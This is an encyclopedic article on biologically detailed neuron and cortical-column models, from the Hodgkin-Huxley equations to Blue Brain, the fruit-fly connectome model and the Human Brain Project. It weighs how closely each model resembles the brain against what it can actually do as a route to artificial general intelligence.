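# Spiking-neuron and cortical-column models as routes to artificial general intelligence

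## Models of neurons, spikes and cortical columns

Spiking-neuron models are computer simulations of individual nerve cells and the electrical pulses they send. Cortical-column models simulate the layered local circuits of the cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain on which perception, language and planning largely depend. Neuroscientists build both kinds of model to understand the brain. A smaller group of researchers also regards them as a route to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to learn and do the broad range of cognitive tasks that people can.

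That second ambition takes several forms. Some projects simulate brain tissue in as much detail as computers allow. The company Numenta and its offshoot, the Thousand Brains Project, base their systems on the repeating columns of the cortex. Other groups build networks of simplified spiking neurons, either to replace the networks behind today's AI or to combine them into a model of a whole cognitive system. Opponents of all these approaches argue that biological detail is unnecessary, because general learning methods will reach the goal with enough computation and data. Much of the disagreement is about what a biological neuron does that a unit in an ordinary neural network doesn't, and how much of that a useful model has to keep.

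### From the membrane to the spike

A neuron is a cell that collects electrical input on a tree of branching fibres (its dendrites) and sends output down a single long fibre (its axon). The fluid outside the cell's membrane contains more sodium, and the fluid inside contains more potassium. Both are ions (charged atoms), so the imbalance produces a voltage across the membrane. At rest, the inside is at about −65 millivolts (mV) relative to the outside. Pores in the membrane, called ion channels, let particular ions through, and many open or close as the voltage changes.

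When input raises the voltage far enough, the membrane produces a spike, which is a brief, all-or-nothing pulse of about 100 mV that travels down the axon. The axon ends at synapses, the junctions with other neurons. There the spike releases a chemical that slightly raises the next cell's voltage at an excitatory synapse or slightly lowers it at an inhibitory one. Synapses differ in strength, and most accounts of learning in the brain describe how those strengths change.

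The mathematics of the spike comes from the giant axon of the squid, a fibre about half a millimetre across and so thick enough to take an electrode lengthwise. Two Cambridge physiologists held the voltage of this fibre at a series of fixed levels, measured the currents that flowed, and fitted equations to the measurements. Hodgkin and Huxley (1952), in *A Quantitative Description of Membrane Current and Its Application to Conduction*, treated the membrane as an electrical circuit with several currents running in parallel. In modern notation, which flips the sign of the voltage in the original, the main equation is

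$$C\frac{dV}{dt} = I - g_{Na}\,m^3h\,(V-E_{Na}) - g_K\,n^4\,(V-E_K) - g_L\,(V-E_L)$$

The left side is the current that charges the membrane, which acts as a capacitor with capacitance $C$ and voltage $V$. $I$ is the input current, from an electrode or from synapses. The three remaining terms are the sodium current, the potassium current and a "leak" current, mainly of chloride. Each is a conductance multiplied by a driving force. For sodium, the driving force $V-E_{Na}$ is the difference between the present voltage and the voltage at which sodium would stop flowing, about +50 mV. For potassium, that voltage is about −77 mV. The constants $g_{Na}$, $g_K$ and $g_L$ are the conductances with every channel open, which are 120, 36 and 0.3 millisiemens per square centimetre.

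Most channels are shut most of the time, and $m$, $h$ and $n$ express this. They are gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that say how far each mechanism is open. The gate $m$ opens the sodium channels, $h$ shuts them again, and $n$ opens the potassium channels. Each follows an equation of its own, which brings the total to four:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \alpha_x(V)\,(1-x) - \beta_x(V)\,x \qquad \text{for } x = m,\ h,\ n$$

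Here $\alpha$ is the rate at which closed gates open and $\beta$ is the rate at which open gates close. Both depend on the voltage. At any fixed voltage, the fraction of gates that are open settles at $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, with a time constant of $1/(\alpha+\beta)$. The table gives the functions that Hodgkin and Huxley fitted and the resting values that follow from them, where $v$ is the rise in voltage above rest in mV and rates are per millisecond.

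| Gate | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | Value at rest | Time constant at rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $m$ (opens sodium) | $0.1(25-v)/(e^{(25-v)/10}-1)$ | $4e^{-v/18}$ | 0.05 | 0.24 ms |
| $h$ (shuts sodium) | $0.07e^{-v/20}$ | $1/(e^{(30-v)/10}+1)$ | 0.60 | 8.5 ms |
| $n$ (opens potassium) | $0.01(10-v)/(e^{(10-v)/10}-1)$ | $0.125e^{-v/80}$ | 0.32 | 5.5 ms |

A spike depends on the gates' different speeds (last column). At rest, $m$ reacts more than twenty times faster than the other two gates. In an axon at rest, $m^3h$ keeps the sodium conductance below a ten-thousandth of its maximum. When a pulse of current raises the voltage by 15 mV, $m$ responds almost at once, sodium channels open, and positive sodium ions flow in. Their charge raises the voltage further, which opens more sodium channels, and this feedback drives the voltage up until it nears +50 mV, where sodium stops flowing. By then the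 slower gates have responded. At 100 mV above rest, $h$ moves toward nearly zero and $n$ toward 0.96, so the sodium channels shut while potassium flows out and lowers the voltage. The potassium channels are also slow to close, so the voltage dips below its resting level before it recovers.

The equations behave almost as if they had a threshold, although they contain none. *Hodgkin-Huxley Model*, an EPFL textbook chapter by Wulfram Gerstner and Werner Kistler, reports simulations in which a one-millisecond pulse of 7.0 microamps per square centimetre sets off a full spike, while a pulse of 6.9 raises the voltage by less than 10 mV. The change is actually smooth, and careful tuning between those two values would produce spikes of intermediate size. A refractory period follows each spike, while the potassium channels are still open and the sodium channels have yet to recover. In the same simulations,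 a second pulse of equal strength triggers a spike only if it comes at least about 15 ms after the first.

Hodgkin and Huxley fitted their constants to currents measured at fixed voltages, then used the equations, unadjusted, to predict how an axon would behave when its voltage was free to change. The predictions were close. They calculated a spike speed of 18.8 metres per second in one fibre, where the measured speed was 21.2, and a threshold about 6 mV above rest, where the observed one was about 8. But they warned against reading the agreement as more than an "empirical description" of how the membrane's permeability changes. They thought equations of a very different form would probably have done as well. For example, a fifth or sixth power of $n$ might have fitted the data better than the fourth power they used, but they judged the gain not worth the extra complication.

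### Two simpler neurons

Hodgkin and Huxley took three weeks to solve the equations for a single spike on a hand-cranked calculator. Computers made the calculation fast for one neuron, but it was still too slow for networks of thousands, so modellers looked for equations that needed less computation and still reproduced the firing of a real cell.

Eugene Izhikevich's *Simple model of spiking neurons* (2003) offers the best-known compromise. It drops the ion channels and keeps two variables, the voltage $V$ and a slower recovery variable $U$ that pulls the voltage back down. NESTML's *izhikevich_neuron*, the documentation of a language for describing neuron models, gives the equations as

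$$\frac{dV}{dt} = 0.04V^2 + 5V + 140 - U + I, \qquad \frac{dU}{dt} = a(bV - U)$$

with one extra rule. When $V$ reaches 30 mV, the model registers a spike, resets $V$ to $c$ and adds $d$ to $U$. The squared term does the job that sodium does in the squid axon, since the higher the voltage climbs, the faster it climbs. $U$ stands in for potassium and for the shutting of the sodium channels. The constants 0.04, 5 and 140 have no meaning in terms of ions. They put $V$ on a scale of millivolts and time on a scale of milliseconds.

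The four free parameters determine how the cell fires. In NEST, a simulator for networks of spiking neurons, the standard values are $a = 0.02$ (how fast $U$ reacts), $b = 0.2$ (how strongly it follows the voltage), $c = -65$ mV and $d = 8$. With these values and no input, the neuron rests at −70 mV with $U$ at −14. If $U$ is held there, a sudden input that raises $V$ above −55 mV triggers a spike. This threshold shifts as $U$ changes with the neuron's recent history, as happens in real neurons. Other parameter settings produce cells that fire in bursts, cells that fire once and then stay silent, and cells that fire when inhibition ends.

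The leaky integrate-and-fire (LIF) neuron strips away more still. It is also far older than the other two: the University of Sussex's *The Integrate-and-fire Neuron Model* dates the basic idea to 1907. The reasoning behind it, as set out in Neuronal Dynamics' *Integrate-And-Fire Models*, another textbook chapter, is that the spikes of a given neuron all look roughly alike. A shape that never varies can't carry information, so the model can leave it out and record only when each spike occurs. What remains is a capacitor with a leak:

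$$\tau\frac{dV}{dt} = -(V - V_{rest}) + RI$$

$R$ is the membrane's resistance, and the time constant $\tau$ sets how quickly the voltage drifts back to rest when input stops. When $V$ reaches a fixed threshold, the neuron fires and $V$ drops to a reset value, here the resting voltage.

An example shows how it behaves. Let $\tau$ be 20 ms and let the threshold lie 15 mV above rest. Switch on a steady current strong enough to lift the voltage by 20 mV if nothing interrupted it. The voltage above rest then follows

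$$V(t) - V_{rest} = 20\,(1 - e^{-t/20})$$

The voltage reaches 15 mV when $e^{-t/20} = 5/20$, at $t = 20\ln(20/5)$, or 27.7 ms. The neuron then fires and resets, so it produces about 36 spikes a second. A current that would lift the voltage by 30 mV gives 72 spikes a second, and a 40 mV lift gives 106. If the current would lift the voltage by 15 mV or less, the neuron never fires, because the leak offsets the input.

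### What each model costs

*Which Model to Use for Cortical Spiking Neurons?* (Izhikevich, 2004) compares eleven spiking-neuron models by how many arithmetic operations each needs to simulate one millisecond and how many of 20 firing behaviours of real neurons it can reproduce. These behaviours include bursting, gradually slowing under steady input, and firing when inhibition ends.

| Model | Time step | Operations per simulated ms | Firing behaviours |
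|---|---|---|---|
| LIF | 1 ms | 4, plus one comparison | Steady firing, a rate that follows the input, summing of inputs |
| Izhikevich | 1 ms | 13 | All 20, with suitable parameters |
| Hodgkin-Huxley | 0.1 ms | 1,200 | All 20, with suitable parameters |

By these figures, a Hodgkin-Huxley neuron takes 300 times as much computation as an LIF neuron and about 92 times as much as Izhikevich's. Izhikevich concluded that the Hodgkin-Huxley model suits questions about measurable physiology and small numbers of cells. He called the LIF neuron "one of the worst models to use in simulations" unless the aim is to prove mathematical results.

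The comparison favours its author's own model because of the step sizes in the table's second column. Izhikevich's model takes one step per millisecond, while the Hodgkin-Huxley model takes ten. Per step, the Hodgkin-Huxley model needs 120 operations and Izhikevich's needs 13, a ratio of about nine. Whether the long step is fair depends on how much error one will accept. *On the capabilities and computational costs of neuron models* (Skocik and Long, 2014) solved all three models with several numerical methods and worked out how small the steps had to be for an accurate answer in each case. The LIF neuron still needed the least computation, but the other two needed about the same amount as each other. Simulators can also look up the $\alpha$ and $\beta$ functions in stored tables, which further reduces the computation the Hodgkin-Huxley model needs. The LIF neuron's ranking therefore holds,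 but the famous factor of 92 is weak evidence about what computers can simulate.

### The LIF neuron beside an ordinary network unit

Most deep learning, including the large language models, runs on artificial neural networks (ANNs). A unit in such a network takes numbers from other units, multiplies each by a weight, adds them up and passes the total through a simple function:

$$y = f\left(\sum_i w_i x_i + b\right)$$

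A common choice of $f$ returns zero for any negative total and returns positive totals unchanged. The unit keeps no state from one input to the next, so the same numbers produce the same output each time.

An LIF neuron also adds up weighted inputs, but it does so over time, and its output at any moment is either a spike or nothing. Suppose each incoming spike raises the voltage by 6 mV, with the time constant and threshold of the earlier example. Three spikes that arrive together add 18 mV, and the neuron fires. If the same three arrive 20 ms apart, most of each spike's effect leaks away before the next arrives, so the voltage peaks at about 9 mV above rest and the neuron doesn't fire. An ANN unit that received only the total of three spikes would give the same output in both cases.

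Under steady input, the LIF neuron doesn't spike until the input reaches a certain strength, and beyond that its firing rate rises with the input. This curve is roughly the ANN function just described, so one can read an ANN unit's output as a firing rate averaged over time. This reading assumes that the average carries what matters and that the exact timing of spikes can be ignored. A spiking neural network (SNN), a network whose units exchange discrete spikes over time, keeps the timing available. However, SNNs are harder to train, because a spike is a sudden jump and the standard training method of deep learning needs smooth changes.

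Engineers usually run the LIF neuron in discrete steps. In the form that Pan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *SpikingBrain*, give for language models, it reads

$$v_{t+1} = \lambda v_t - V_{th}\,s_t + x_{t+1}, \qquad s_t = 1 \text{ if } v_t \ge V_{th}, \text{ otherwise } 0$$

Here $\lambda$ is the fraction of the voltage that remains after one step (0.95 for a time constant of 20 ms and steps of 1 ms), $x$ is the input, and firing subtracts the threshold $V_{th}$ instead of resetting the voltage outright. Pan and colleagues found that the leak and the reset made training more complicated and less stable, so their neuron has no leak and converts each incoming value into a whole number of spikes in a single step. Its threshold adapts, an idea they took from biology. This neuron, used in a spiking language model, is still less lifelike than the leaky model, which Izhikevich wanted nobody to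 use in simulations of cortex.

### Layers, microcircuits and columns

A neuron model does not specify how to connect the neurons, so column theories use the cortex as a guide. The human cortex is a sheet two to four millimetres thick that contains about 16 billion neurons. According to Gerstner's *Introduction to Hodgkin-Huxley models*, brain tissue at the scale of one millimetre holds some 10,000 neurons and 3 kilometres of wiring.

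Under a microscope, most of the sheet shows six layers, which anatomists number from the surface inwards. Layer 1 has few cell bodies and consists mostly of fibres. Layers 2 and 3 send much of their output to other parts of the cortex. Layer 4 is the main entry point for signals from the senses, which reach it through the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. Layer 5 sends signals out of the cortex, to the brainstem and spinal cord among other places, and layer 6 sends signals back to the thalamus. The proportions vary between areas, and layer 4 is thick in visual cortex but so thin in motor cortex that anatomists long described it as missing.

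Roughly four in five cortical neurons are excitatory, and the rest are inhibitory cells of many kinds. Their connections follow a typical pattern, which neuroscientists call the cortical microcircuit. In its simplest version, a signal enters at layer 4, passes up to layers 2 and 3, then goes down to layer 5 and on to layer 6, which feeds back to layer 4 and the thalamus. Inhibitory cells at each stage limit the excitation. This version includes only the strongest pathways, and many others run between layers, within them and sideways across the cortex.

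The idea of the cortical column comes from experiments in the 1950s, when the physiologist Vernon Mountcastle lowered electrodes into the part of a cat's cortex that handles touch. When the electrode went straight down, neurons at every depth tended to respond to the same kind of stimulus on the same patch of the body. When it went in at a slant, the stimulus they responded to changed abruptly along the way. Mountcastle inferred that the cortex consists of vertical columns of cells, each a few tenths of a millimetre wide and running through all the layers. Later work described much thinner minicolumns within these columns, each containing around a hundred neurons.

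The borders between columns are clearer in some parts of the cortex than in others. In the whisker area of a mouse's cortex, layer 4 contains visible clumps of cells, one for each whisker. In the primary visual cortex of cats and monkeys, neurons in a vertical line prefer edges of the same orientation, but the preferred orientation mostly shifts gradually across the surface, so any line drawn between columns is partly a convention. Over much of the cortex, no one has found a visible border. The anatomy therefore supports a vertical organisation more firmly than it supports a set of separate, repeating modules. It does not show whether all columns run the same algorithm, which is the hypothesis Numenta built on.

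### Likeness and performance

Any system in this field can be judged separately on how closely it resembles the brain and on what it can do. Comparing the model with recordings and anatomy shows whether its spikes have the right shape, its cells fire in the right patterns, and its wiring matches the tissue. Scores on tasks measure its abilities.

Evidence that a model resembles the brain is easily confused with evidence that it can perform tasks. Izhikevich built a network of 1,000 model neurons that ran in real time on a desktop computer and produced rhythms in the frequency bands found in real brains, including patterns like those of sleep. This showed a resemblance to the brain, but the network had no task to perform. Similarly, the Hodgkin-Huxley model matches the squid axon more closely than most biological theories match what they describe, but an isolated axon doesn't solve problems.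 *SpikingBrain* is a working language model, but its neurons are much simpler than real ones and omit even the membrane leak.

A model can also resemble the brain at one level but not at another. It can have accurate ion channels but random wiring, or accurate columns built from crude units, and "brain-like" may refer to either. Resemblance matters to the claim that copying the brain leads to general intelligence only if it improves performance. The direct test is to build the same system with and without the biological feature, keeping size, data and training equal, and compare the scores.

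## Simulating brain tissue in detail as a route to intelligence

Detailed brain simulation keeps as many biological features as possible, so it doesn't require knowing which ones improve performance. The argument for it is that brains produce intelligence and consist of cells and connections that obey ordinary physics. A faithful enough copy of those cells and connections should therefore be intelligent too, even if nobody understands why. *Can we accurately bridge neurobiology to brain-inspired AGI* (Deca, Barry and Chakrabarty, 2024) still lists full replication of the brain's physical structure as one approach to AGI.

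### Copying without understanding

The best-known advocate of this view is Henry Markram, a neuroscientist who launched the Blue Brain Project with IBM in 2005 at EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne. Markram (2006) discussed Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov at chess by considering 200 million moves a second. He suggested that all of AI might, like Deep Blue, be a collection of if-then conditions, and that learning algorithms merely collected more of them automatically. He thought biology worked differently. Atoms combine into molecules, molecules into cells and cells into brain regions, and each step produces something that studying the parts alone would not explain. Markram thought that interacting neurons might add further steps, and that a biologically accurate model could retrace them. On Blue Brain's supercomputer, processors would act as neurons and the links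 between them as axons, "allowing a fundamentally different form of intelligence to emerge".

He also explained why simpler neurons wouldn't be enough. There are always many ways to engineer a function, so a simple network that performs it may work nothing like the brain. That is a good reason to model neurons in detail if the aim is to explain the brain, but a much weaker one if the aim is AGI, where any design that works is acceptable.

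Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, gave the more careful version of the argument. Whole brain emulation means scanning a particular brain and building a software model that behaves in essentially the same way. The two Oxford researchers distinguished it from simulation by treating the brain as a system with a state $x$, an input $I$ and an output $O$:

$$x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), \qquad O(t) = g(x(t))$$

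A model has its own state and its own versions of $f$ and $g$. It simulates the brain if it gives the same outputs, within some tolerance, from the same starting state and inputs. It emulates the brain if its rule for moving from one state to the next also matches $f$, apart from a relabelling of the states. No model could meet this standard exactly, since the brain is probably chaotic and tiny errors would grow. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggested a looser standard, in which the model's errors stay smaller than the brain's noise.

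*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference between imitating a person and emulating their brain with the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably invent one. An emulation would recall the memory or report that it had none.

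Sandberg and Bostrom argue that an emulation needs a database of the brain's low-level parts and the local rules by which those parts change, but not a theory of what the whole system is doing. For example, if rhythms across the cortex help to bind ideas together, a correct model of the neurons will produce those rhythms even if the modellers don't know what they are for. Sandberg and Bostrom concede that some functional understanding is necessary in practice, because someone has to decide which data to collect.

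That decision depends on an assumption the roadmap calls scale separation. A program that emulates an old computer can reproduce the bits in its memory and ignore the voltages in its circuits, because the logic doesn't depend on the electrical details. Turbulent fluids have no comparable cut-off below which details can be ignored. If the brain has none either, the roadmap concludes that emulation is infeasible. In an informal poll at the 2007 workshop behind the roadmap, participants placed the cut-off between networks of spiking neurons and models that also track the concentrations of chemicals within each cell. The participants were already interested in the project, and no experiment had settled the matter.

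The roadmap defines levels of success that are useful for judging later work. A "functional brain emulation" produces basic activity typical of the species, such as the slow waves of sleep. A "species generic" emulation produces the species' full range of behaviour and can learn as its members do. Of the two, only a species-generic emulation of a human brain would amount to AGI.

### Blue Brain's block of rat cortex

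Blue Brain began with the part of a two-week-old rat's cortex that handles touch from the hind limb. Markram, Muller and colleagues (2015), in *Reconstruction and Simulation of Neocortical Microcircuitry*, built a model of a small block of it in six stages:

1. **Shapes.** The team recorded and labelled more than 14,000 neurons in slices of rat brain. The stains were good enough to classify 2,052 of them, and 1,009 became three-dimensional digital models. Together with reports in the literature, they gave 55 types of shape. Software repaired damaged branches and made copies with random variations, to supply enough cells.
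2. **Positions.** The block measured 0.29 cubic millimetres and ran through all six layers. The team filled it with about 31,000 neurons, following estimates of the density of each type in each layer.
3. **Wiring.** Nobody had measured which of these neurons connect. Software found the places where the branches of two cells overlapped, then kept only as many contacts as matched experimental counts of synapses. About 8 million connections remained, with 37 million synapses between them.
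4. **Electrical behaviour.** Each cell received ion channels of the Hodgkin-Huxley type, adjusted until it fired like recorded cells of its class. Combining shape with firing pattern gave 207 types of neuron.
5. **Synapses.** The team had measurements for some pairs of cell types and used rules drawn from them to fill in the rest.
6. **Input.** Fibres from the thalamus allowed the experimenters to stimulate the finished block.

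The simulated tissue reproduced a range of experiments on brain slices and living animals. Markram and colleagues emphasise that they did this "without parameter tuning", meaning that they fitted the individual parts to data but didn't then adjust the network to match the experiments. They also found a sharp transition between neurons firing together and firing independently, which could be triggered by changing the calcium concentration around the cells.

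This is strong evidence that the simulated block resembles real brain tissue, although most of its wiring is a prediction. It is not evidence of ability, because the block had no task and its synapses had no rule for lasting learning. The project's simulations were also slow, needing about five minutes around 2012 to compute one second of activity.

The group kept enlarging the model. *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry* (Isbister, Ecker and colleagues, 2026) describes a version with 4.2 million detailed neurons and 13.2 billion synapses, covering eight neighbouring regions of rat cortex. The group presents it as a tool for repeating and extending laboratory experiments, and no longer aims to produce intelligence with it.

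### Simple cells with realistic wiring

Tobias Potjans and Markus Diesmann made the opposite compromise, keeping the wiring of the cortex as realistic as the data allowed but using the simple LIF neuron. The two main sources of wiring data, electrical recordings and anatomical tracing, gave different maps. In *Connectivity explains cell-type specific activity* (2011), they measured the discrepancies, combined the maps into one, and used further experiments to work out which inhibitory cells receive input from other layers. The journal version followed in 2014.

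The model represents the sensory cortex beneath one square millimetre of surface, with 77,169 neurons and about 300 million synapses. Layers 2/3, 4, 5 and 6 each have one excitatory and one inhibitory population of neurons. According to *Performance Comparison of the Digital Neuromorphic Hardware SpiNNaker and the Neural Network Simulation Software NEST* (2018), the survey data give only the probability that a neuron in one population connects to a neuron in another, and the individual connections are drawn at random. Inhibitory synapses are on average four times as strong as most excitatory ones. Random spikes at fixed average rates replace input from the rest of the brain.

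With this input, the neurons fire irregularly and out of step, at rates that differ by layer much as they do in an awake animal at rest. The inhibitory cells fire faster than the excitatory ones. Open Source Brain's *Spiking cortical network model*, a library entry for the model, points out that both kinds of cell have identical internal properties, so the difference in firing rate must come from the connections. Cells in the Blue Brain model differ in too many ways for researchers to isolate a cause this clearly.

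Computers can now simulate a network of this size faster than real time. In the 2018 comparison, it ran about three times slower than real time on an ordinary cluster and about 20 times slower on SpiNNaker, a neuromorphic machine in Manchester. In 2023, *neuroAIx-Framework* reported purpose-built hardware that ran it 20 times faster than real time. The network is now a standard benchmark for simulators, but running it faster does not make it do anything more, because its only input is noise.

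*Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex* (2024) describes a much larger model, with 3.5 million neurons and 43 billion synapses, in which one such microcircuit represents each area of a human hemisphere. The model reproduces some features of resting activity seen in recordings and brain scans, but only after the modellers strengthened the connections between areas. Where wiring data were missing, they used data from other species.

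### The cat, the mouse and the meaning of scale

In November 2009 a team at IBM led by Dharmendra Modha announced a simulation larger than a cat's cortex. It had 1.6 billion neurons and 8.87 trillion synapses, and ran hundreds of times slower than real time on a supercomputer with 147,456 processors. It won the Gordon Bell Prize, a leading award in supercomputing. Markram, whose own project depended on IBM's machines, wrote to the company's chief technology officer calling the announcement a hoax. He objected that Modha's neurons were points with no branches and that the simulation didn't come close to the complexity of an ant's brain.

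Markram was right that a model's neuron count is a poor measure of its detail. In 2006 he had written that Blue Brain's computer could simulate 100 million simple neurons, about as many as a mouse has, but he hadn't called that a mouse brain. Still, neither side had any evidence about ability. Modha's network couldn't do anything a cat does, and the far more detailed Blue Brain column couldn't do anything a rat does.

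Sixteen years later, in November 2025, a team from the Allen Institute in Seattle and several Japanese institutions presented a simulation of the whole mouse cortex that combined large scale with detailed neurons. It ran on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer, and had about 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses across 86 regions. Each neuron was divided into many compartments so that voltage could vary along its branches. Simulating one second of activity took about 32 seconds. The work demonstrated computing capacity. The model left out the lasting changes in synapses that underlie learning and neuromodulators (chemicals such as dopamine that alter how whole circuits behave), and it did not perform a task.

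Processing power is no longer the main obstacle to simulating a brain, at least for brains smaller than a human's. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a whole mouse brain with simplified neurons needs around 0.1 petaflops (100 trillion operations a second), which a single modern graphics chip can supply. Memory is a tighter constraint, because the model would need one to two terabytes and a single chip holds at most 288 gigabytes. The researchers consider the shortage of data a more fundamental limit than processing power or memory.

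### What a fly's wiring can predict

The fruit fly is the largest animal whose adult brain has a complete connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) turned that map into a working model with as few additions as possible. Each of its 127,400 neurons is an identical LIF unit. The model has some 50 million synapses, and the number between two cells sets the strength of their connection. A separate prediction of each cell's neurotransmitter determines whether it excites or inhibits other cells. Most remaining constants came from earlier work on flies, which left one free parameter, the amount by which a single synapse changes the voltage of the next cell.

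The main test was feeding. When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts the largest segment. Shiu and colleagues made the model's sugar-sensing neurons fire at 100 spikes a second, and MN9 responded in every run. When they randomly shuffled the connection strengths while keeping their overall distribution, MN9 responded in one run out of 100, so the response depended on the fly's particular wiring. This is close to the controlled comparison that most brain models lack, although it tests a reflex, not general ability.

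They also tested the model against living flies, using light to switch on 106 types of neuron, one at a time, and watching for movement of the proboscis. The model had predicted that 11 types would cause movement, and 10 did. Of the 95 types predicted to cause no movement, four did cause it. The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%. But most types cause no movement, so a model that always predicted "no movement" would have scored 87%. A better measure is that the model identified 10 of the 14 types that caused movement, with one false alarm. Futurism later reported the result as 95% accuracy in predicting the fly's motor behaviour, a much broader claim than the experiment supports.

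Every neuron in the model is silent until something excites it, so switching on an inhibitory cell by itself can't affect the others. In a real brain, silencing one cell can allow another to fire, which may be why the model missed a cell type called Phantom. It also missed a type called Usnea, which a follow-up experiment suggested relies on neuropeptides, signalling molecules that the model omits. The model also can't learn, because its synapses never change.

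### The virtual fly of 2026

In March 2026 the company Eon Systems released a video of a simulated fly that walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae, and eats. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that the company described this as a complete brain emulation connected to a virtual body. Eon's own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), more modestly describes combining existing parts: the Shiu model, a published model of the fly's visual system, and a published virtual body with 87 joints. Philip Shiu was on the Eon team.

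The software alternates between brain and body every 15 milliseconds. Events in the virtual world activate sensory neurons, activity spreads through the wiring, and the software converts the firing of a few output neurons into commands for the body. The table separates what the connectome contributed from what came from other sources.

| Behaviour | What the connectome model computed | What the team added |
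|---|---|---|
| Feeding | The path from sugar-sensing neurons to MN9 | The firing rates that represent a taste, and the link from MN9 to a feeding movement |
| Grooming | The path from touch neurons in the antennae to the neurons that command grooming | "Virtual dust" as the trigger, and a controller for the leg movements |
| Walking and turning | The firing of a few neurons associated with speed and steering | The conversion of firing into speed and direction, and a controller trained to imitate a walking fly |
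| Vision | Activity spreading from the visual neurons | A separate visual network, itself trained on a task, whose output barely affects behaviour |

The brain model selects among behaviours and steers, while separately built controllers move the legs. A real fly sends commands from its brain through more than 1,000 descending neurons, and the demonstration uses a handful. Eon Systems acknowledges that the team chose the mappings between brain and body by hand and "somewhat arbitrarily". Hunger, hormones and learning are largely missing. The company also says the result doesn't prove structure alone is enough to recover a fly's behaviour.

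Zanichelli and colleagues' definition requires an emulation to behave like the original for the same underlying reasons. The path from sugar to MN9 arguably meets this requirement to some extent, but the walking does not. Shiu also co-wrote their report, so the stricter definition comes partly from inside the project.

### Ten years, twice

Markram attached dates to his predictions, which makes them easy to check.

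| Forecast | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| An accurate model of a rat column (2006) | 2008 | A "first-draft" reconstruction in 2015 |
| A detailed cellular model of the neocortex (2006) | 2011 | The mouse cortex on Fugaku in 2025, from another group |
| A cellular model of the whole brain (2006) | About 2016 | None for any mammal |
| A model of the human brain (2009) | 2019 | None |

At the end of his 2009 TED talk, *Supercomputing the brain's secrets*, Markram said that it would take ten years to build a brain and that, if the project succeeded, it would send a hologram to speak at the conference. Funders and the public mostly heard this forecast, but he had been less confident earlier. The 2006 article allowed for an error of "a decade or two". Boston University's *Mind over matter* reported that, three months after the article appeared, he told an audience in Boston that the work "may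 not be completed in our lifetime".

The European Commission then chose the idea for one of its two flagship research programmes. The Human Brain Project ran from October 2013 to September 2023 and cost about €607 million, of which the EU paid €406 million. In Weizmann USA's *Advancing Technology*, Markram described a virtual brain that researchers would reserve time on, as astronomers do on a large telescope. Its wiring plan would also inspire "brainlike computers and intelligent robots".

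In July 2014, less than a year after the project began, more than 150 neuroscientists sent the Commission an open letter, and hundreds more soon signed it. They objected to the narrow focus on bottom-up simulation, to the removal of cognitive neuroscience from the core programme, and to the way a few people controlled the money. They said they would not apply for the project's partner funding unless an independent review led to changes. A mediation committee agreed with much of the criticism. In 2015 the project's board dissolved the three-person executive committee that Markram led, and the project shifted its focus to shared infrastructure.

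By its end, the Human Brain Project had produced a detailed atlas of the human brain, an online platform of data and tools called EBRAINS, two large neuromorphic machines, and patient-specific models that doctors were testing as a guide to epilepsy surgery. It had not simulated a human brain. Blue Brain closed at the end of 2024 and left its models to a non-profit, the Open Brain Institute. Both projects produced useful science, but neither produced a system that could perform a cognitive task.

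### Missing parameters, missing behaviour

Some scientists doubted Blue Brain from the start. Lehrer (2008), in *Out of the Blue*, recalls that they called it a waste of money and talent and said that neuroscience needed more molecular biologists, not a supercomputer. Their complaint has held up fairly well, because the models lack measurements more than anything else. Connectomes show where the synapses are, but most contain little about the receptors, ion channels and neuropeptides that determine what each synapse does. In place of the missing data, Shiu and colleagues used a single constant for 50 million synapses, and Markram and colleagues used rules extrapolated from a limited number of recordings.

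Zanichelli and colleagues note that recording neural activity is often not enough to determine a model's parameters, because different parameters can produce the same activity. Researchers also have to switch individual cells on and off and measure what follows. They can do this across much of a worm's nervous system, but not a mammal's. No one has yet recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. In humans, the largest volume mapped at the level of synapses is about one cubic millimetre, and people have fully checked only 104 of the roughly 16,000 neurons in it.

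There is also the matter of behaviour, on which the record so far is thin.

| Simulation | Neuron model | Neurons | Synapses | Speed | What it reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM (2009) | Simplified, no branches | 1.6 billion | 8.87 trillion | Hundreds of times slower than real time | Waves and rhythms of activity |
| Potjans-Diesmann (2014) | LIF | 77,169 | 300 million | Up to 20 times faster | Resting firing rates by layer |
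| Blue Brain (2015) | Detailed, with ion channels | 31,000 | 37 million | Slower | Slice and live-animal experiments |
| Fly brain (2024) | LIF | 127,400 | 50 million | Fits on one graphics chip | Feeding and grooming pathways |
| Mouse cortex on Fugaku (2025) | Detailed, with compartments | 9 million | 26 billion | 32 times slower | Spontaneous activity |

None of these models learned anything, and none has a score on a test of ability. The fly model comes closest to behaviour, and it uses some of the simplest neurons in the table. Its success came from an accurate wiring diagram, which the mammalian models don't have. This weakens the case that detailed neurons matter most, although feeding and grooming are near-reflexes and may not need such detail. Spaun, a spiking model, does perform tasks, but its designers specified the function of each part in advance instead of copying brain tissue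 without understanding it.

Defenders of detailed simulation reply that critics are judging it by the wrong standard, because its purpose is to help neuroscientists combine scattered data, find gaps, and run experiments that would be impossible in living tissue. Potjans and Diesmann's result about inhibitory cells and the fly model's list of neurons worth testing are good examples. *Rebuilding the brain with neuromorphic computing* (Scallan, 2026) interviews Oliver Rhodes, an engineer who works on neuromorphic computing at the University of Manchester. He also names understanding the brain as one of the field's two main uses, alongside AI tasks, but warns that too little is known about the brain for it to be an easy blueprint.

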